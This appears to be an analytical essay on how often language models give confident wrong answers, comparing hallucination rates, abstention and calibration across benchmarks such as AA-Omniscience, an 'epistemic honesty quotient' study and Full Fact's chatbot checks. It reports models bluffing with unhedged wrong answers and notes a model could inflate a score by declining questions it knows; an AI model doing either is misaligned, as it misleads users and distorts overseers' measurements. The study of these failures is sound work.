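Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones when the benchmark launched in November 2025. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 were the most accurate, with 39% of answers right, but their hallucination rates, the share of questions they failed to get right to which they gave wrong answers, were 81% and 64%. Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 16% right but had a hallucination rate of 26%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took first place with a net score of 13, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed mainly to its accuracy. Its hallucination rate was 88%, and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash's was 91%.

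The next table shows later results on the same set of questions. Some of its figures follow from the formulas above. For example, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a net score of 33, and the model got 55% of the questions right, so it must have got about 22% wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
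| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 39% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 8% | 15% |

Google's rate fell from 88% to 15% in less than a year because its models declined to answer far more often. Gemini 4 Argon answered fewer questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro, so greater knowledge doesn't explain the drop.

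It is unclear from the scores what Google changed. Experiments on small models show that several changes could have this effect, including preference pairs that reward admitting ignorance and correctness rewards that penalise wrong answers more than abstentions. A developer can evidently produce a leading chat model that seldom guesses when told not to. This counts against the strongest form of the claim, that preference training inevitably produces models that bluff.

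Declining more often also reduces the number of right answers. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon and GPT-6 Astra had almost the same net score, 42 and 43, but Astra's accuracy was 13 points higher, and it also gave about 11 points more wrong answers. If each error subtracted three points instead of one, Astra would score about 6 and Argon about 28. A developer who cares mainly about accuracy and one who cares mainly about errors would reasonably choose different models, so the scoring rule matters as much here as it did in training.

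### Current results

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the question set. Version 1.1 removes questions that had been published or had become too easy, corrects ambiguous ones and adds new ones. Its 3,000 questions are all private, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

Net scores fell by an average of only two points, but some hallucination rates changed much more. Argon's dropped from 15% to 4%, whereas Astra's hardly moved, from 51% to 50%. Comparing Argon's 4% with Gemini 3 Pro's 88% would therefore exaggerate Google's improvement, so 15% is the fairer figure.

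These results on the new questions come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and, for Claude Fable 5.2, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in early December. The shares of wrong answers and the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 are calculated from the other figures and rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |
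| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5, but it gives fewer wrong answers because it answers far more questions correctly. The two measures can move in opposite directions as a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 30. Its hallucination rate is 40%, because it answered 20 of the 50 questions it didn't get right instead of declining them. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it still gives 20 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 67% (20 of 30).

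Anthropic's results on the original questions show a similar pattern. The newer model, Fable 5.1, had a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 4.1 (73% versus 48%) but answered a smaller share of questions wrongly (24% versus 31%). Judged by hallucination rate alone, Fable 5.1 would seem less reliable.

The share of wrong answers is more useful for deciding how far to trust a model, but the hallucination rate is more relevant to the claim about competence because it covers only questions the model failed. However, models don't all fail on the same questions. The questions a knowledgeable model still gets wrong may be those on which it treats a wrong answer as known. Cheang and colleagues found that errors connected to a familiar name look almost like correct recall inside the model, and that refusal training rarely removes them. Such errors could make up a large share of a strong model's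 failures, which would raise its hallucination rate even if the model had become better at recognising other gaps in its knowledge.

A low rate isn't always a sign of good judgement, either. In one set of Artificial Analysis results on the original questions, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A model can achieve a low rate by declining almost everything. Argon clearly does better than that, since 96% of its clearly right or wrong answers were right, but it got fewer than half the questions right overall. It probably declined some questions where attempting an answer would have raised its net score on average.

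Guessing also depends on how a model is run. Carbon's hallucination rate was 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort. Its training was the same in both cases, so the extra reasoning must have changed how often the model gave a wrong answer.

Published "hallucination rates" often can't be compared. OpenAI first reported a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on its own test, then changed it to 2% on launch day (Fortune, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay*, 2026). The same model has a rate of about 50% on AA-Omniscience, which uses difficult questions and excludes correct answers from the calculation.

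### Differences between fields

The best model in one field isn't necessarily the best in another. In the original results, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a weaker model, came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. A good overall score is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a model will answer a lawyer's or an engineer's questions.

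These comparisons don't show whether models guess more in some fields than in others. Jackson and colleagues scaled the scores within each field, from the worst model to the best, so a top position in law means only that the other models did worse in law. They also caution that the 600 public questions are too few for reliable results by field.

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of very hard questions written by specialists. Artificial Analysis tested leading models on HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 questions that mainly require reasoning and 500 that mainly require knowledge. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions. Missing facts seem to limit these models more than poor reasoning does, at least on exam questions. These scores don't measure how confident the models were when they were wrong.

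AA-Omniscience is also a narrow test of domain fit. Its answers are short facts, such as names, dates and numbers, that a model either recalls or doesn't. A model could decline every obscure question in the benchmark and still supply a fatigue limit for an aluminium bracket, even though aluminium alloys generally don't have one.

### Questions whose answers the model cannot have

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, compared several kinds of question that a model should usually decline. They cite DeVilling's *The Polite Liar* as part of their motivation, so their study comes unusually close to testing the behaviour that critics describe. They wrote 3,000 questions, divided equally among four kinds:

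- Questions about invented people, places, organisations, scientific concepts and works
- Questions about events after the model's training data ended
- Questions about real but very obscure facts
- Questions about a document from which the researchers had removed the answer

They put these questions to 14 models in August 2026, without search tools and with step-by-step reasoning turned off. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A set of fixed rules classed each answer as an abstention, a hedged answer, a correct answer without a hedge or a wrong answer without a hedge. The researchers then calculated an "epistemic honesty quotient":

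quotient = 0.30 × restraint + 0.45 × (1 − unhedged wrong answers) + 0.25 × (1 − ECE)

Restraint is the share of answers that abstain or hedge, and the ECE covers only unhedged answers. These are some of the results:

| Model | Restraint | Unhedged wrong answers | ECE | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 16% | 14% | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 11% | 42% | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 32% | 55% | 0.59 |
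| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 39% | 74% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 63% | 37% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 65% | 70% | 0.31 |

A model that declines often is not necessarily well calibrated. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined or hedged more than any other model, but when it committed to an answer, its confidence was a much poorer guide to correctness than Claude Sonnet 5's. GPT-5.4-mini answered most questions wrongly and without hedging, yet it had the second-lowest expected calibration error (ECE). Its confidence scores could give a user some warning, but only if the user asked for them.

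The models did best when they could see that information was missing. The researchers put the missing value back into 259 of the documents and asked the same questions again. Across all the models, 99.2% of these answers were correct, while on the versions without the value, the models abstained or hedged 96.6% of the time. The models were therefore not refusing every question, and nearly all of them recognised when a document didn't contain the answer.

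Models differed much more on questions about invented things, where the quotient ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. Those that did well on these questions also tended to do well on recent events and obscure facts. Performance on the documents poorly predicted performance on the other three kinds. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first on documents and tenth on invented things, while Claude Sonnet 4 ranked eleventh on documents and first on invented things. With only 14 models, the researchers can't rule out a moderate relationship, but noticing a gap in a text seems to be a different ability from noticing a gap in one's own knowledge.

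When a user asks about a field the model doesn't know well, the prompt may not show what the model lacks. Most current models will probably notice if a standards document supplied by the user omits a value for an aluminium alloy, but the prompt contains no such cue if the user asks the same question without the document.

Leaving calibration aside, a model could raise its quotient by declining questions it knew the answers to. An abstention counts towards both restraint and the avoidance of wrong answers, so it contributes 0.75 of a question's weight, while a correct unhedged answer contributes only 0.45. This is possible in practice because the models answered nearly a quarter of the obscure questions correctly without hedging. The study also had no matching answerable questions for the three kinds that tested the models' own knowledge, so excessive caution on those would not have lowered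 a model's score.

Two people independently labelled 560 answers, and they agreed with each other far more often than the rules for classifying answers agreed with their final labels. The rules understated restraint by about 14 percentage points on average, but by less for Claude models than for the others. Part of Claude's lead in the table is therefore an artefact, but not all of it, because the four Claude models still took the top four places when Şenol and colleagues used the human labels.

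Newer models may do better. In all four pairs of older and newer models from the same family, the newer one scored higher, by an average of 0.05. Four pairs are too few to establish a general trend. GPT-5.4-mini, which showed the largest improvement, still ranked twelfth out of 14.

Every question in this study had a definite answer or a definite reason why the model couldn't know it. Other questions have no valid answer for anyone, and more capable models don't necessarily handle these better. AbstentionBench, which includes many such questions, found in 2025 that training models to reason made their abstention worse by 24% on average, even in maths and science. In the later experiments, correctness rewards also made models refuse unanswerable maths problems less often. Gemini 4 Carbon similarly hallucinated more at high effort, although the cause there is the amount of reasoning, not a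 difference in training.

### Answers that are right somewhere else

The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact tested leading models on the kinds of questions people commonly ask, which benchmarks of difficult facts don't cover. It asked the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, ranging from simple facts to subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, and fact checkers assessed the answers by hand. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that no model repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive subjects. But some answers presented outdated information as current, and one model failed to keep giving a coherent answer.

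The most relevant finding is that several models described rules specific to England, Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland as if they applied across the UK. This is a real-world failure of domain fit that closely resembles the aluminium bracket example. The answer states a real rule, probably clearly and confidently, but applies it to a case it doesn't cover.

Preference training could easily miss this sort of error. A rater in England would have good reason to mark an answer that gave the English rule as correct, and would see a longer answer with three exceptions as less direct. This is only a possible explanation, since Full Fact studied the chatbots' answers and not their training. The models may also have learned the English rule more thoroughly because more people write about it.

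In a separate trial, Full Fact identified 39 major errors in five months when it asked chatbots about false claims circulating online. For instance, most of the models it asked about an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window described it as real. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. These questions concern events too recent for a model to rely on its training, and it may find little reliable information by searching. Whether 39 errors is a lot depends on how many answers Full Fact checked.

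*How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test in which a fifth of the medical answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports findings by the Open Data Institute and quotes the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which concluded that leading models "continue to give confident but incorrect answers at significant rates".

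That conclusion predates the large fall in Google's hallucination rate, but Fable 5.2's rate of 57% suggests that it still applies to some of the best models. These reports are good evidence that users still receive wrong answers in fields where mistakes matter. They are weaker evidence of overconfidence, because a count of bad answers doesn't show whether the chatbot warned the user or whether it sounds equally sure when it is right.

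### Why hard questions make models look overconfident

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) reported calibration errors above 70% for models that answered fewer than one question in ten correctly. Those models were badly overconfident on the exam, but the size of the error depends on how hard the exam was as well as on how the models expressed confidence. Poor calibration on hard questions is therefore weaker evidence against RLHF than it often seems.

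A model's calibration on an exam can improve solely because it answers more questions correctly. A model that states 90% confidence in every answer would be overconfident by 82 points at 8% accuracy, but by only 22 points at 68%, the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond. It would seem to have become much more honest about its limits, although its confidence hadn't changed.

The way researchers choose hard questions can make a model look more overconfident than it is. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Someone building a difficult benchmark then keeps all 100 questions it got wrong and only 50 of those it got right. On this benchmark, the same model has 90% confidence and 33% accuracy, so it appears overconfident by 57 percentage points.

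Phan and colleagues screened out questions that leading models could answer, and Jackson and colleagues also used models' results to keep their questions hard. This affects the results of the models used for screening most, but it also affects other models that tend to make the same mistakes. The gap between confidence and accuracy on a hard benchmark therefore overstates how overconfident a model is in general. The errors still matter, because a user with a very hard question receives a confident wrong answer.

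Nor does a large gap identify preference training as the cause, since Damani and colleagues' base model was already badly overconfident without it.

The hallucination rate partly avoids the problem. A model that attempts everything has a rate near 100% on both easy and hard questions, so difficulty alone can't explain why GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86% and Argon 15% on the same questions. The difference must come from how readily the two models decline to answer and, to some extent, from which questions each one failed. But the models also differ in their pretraining data, size and every later stage of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training.

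The studies by Jackson and colleagues and by Şenol and colleagues also compared different models rather than successive stages of one model's training, so neither can test the third part of the claim. Proskurina and colleagues came closer by comparing base and finished models, but they couldn't separate the effects of preference training from those of supervised fine-tuning.

A better test is feasible with Tülu 3, because its checkpoints from each training stage are public and researchers can compare its answers immediately before and after preference training. To remove the effect of difficulty, they could choose two sets of questions on which the earlier model is equally accurate and equally confident, one from a field that the preference data cover well and one from a field that the data barely cover. If the claim is right, preference training should increase overconfidence more in the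 second field.
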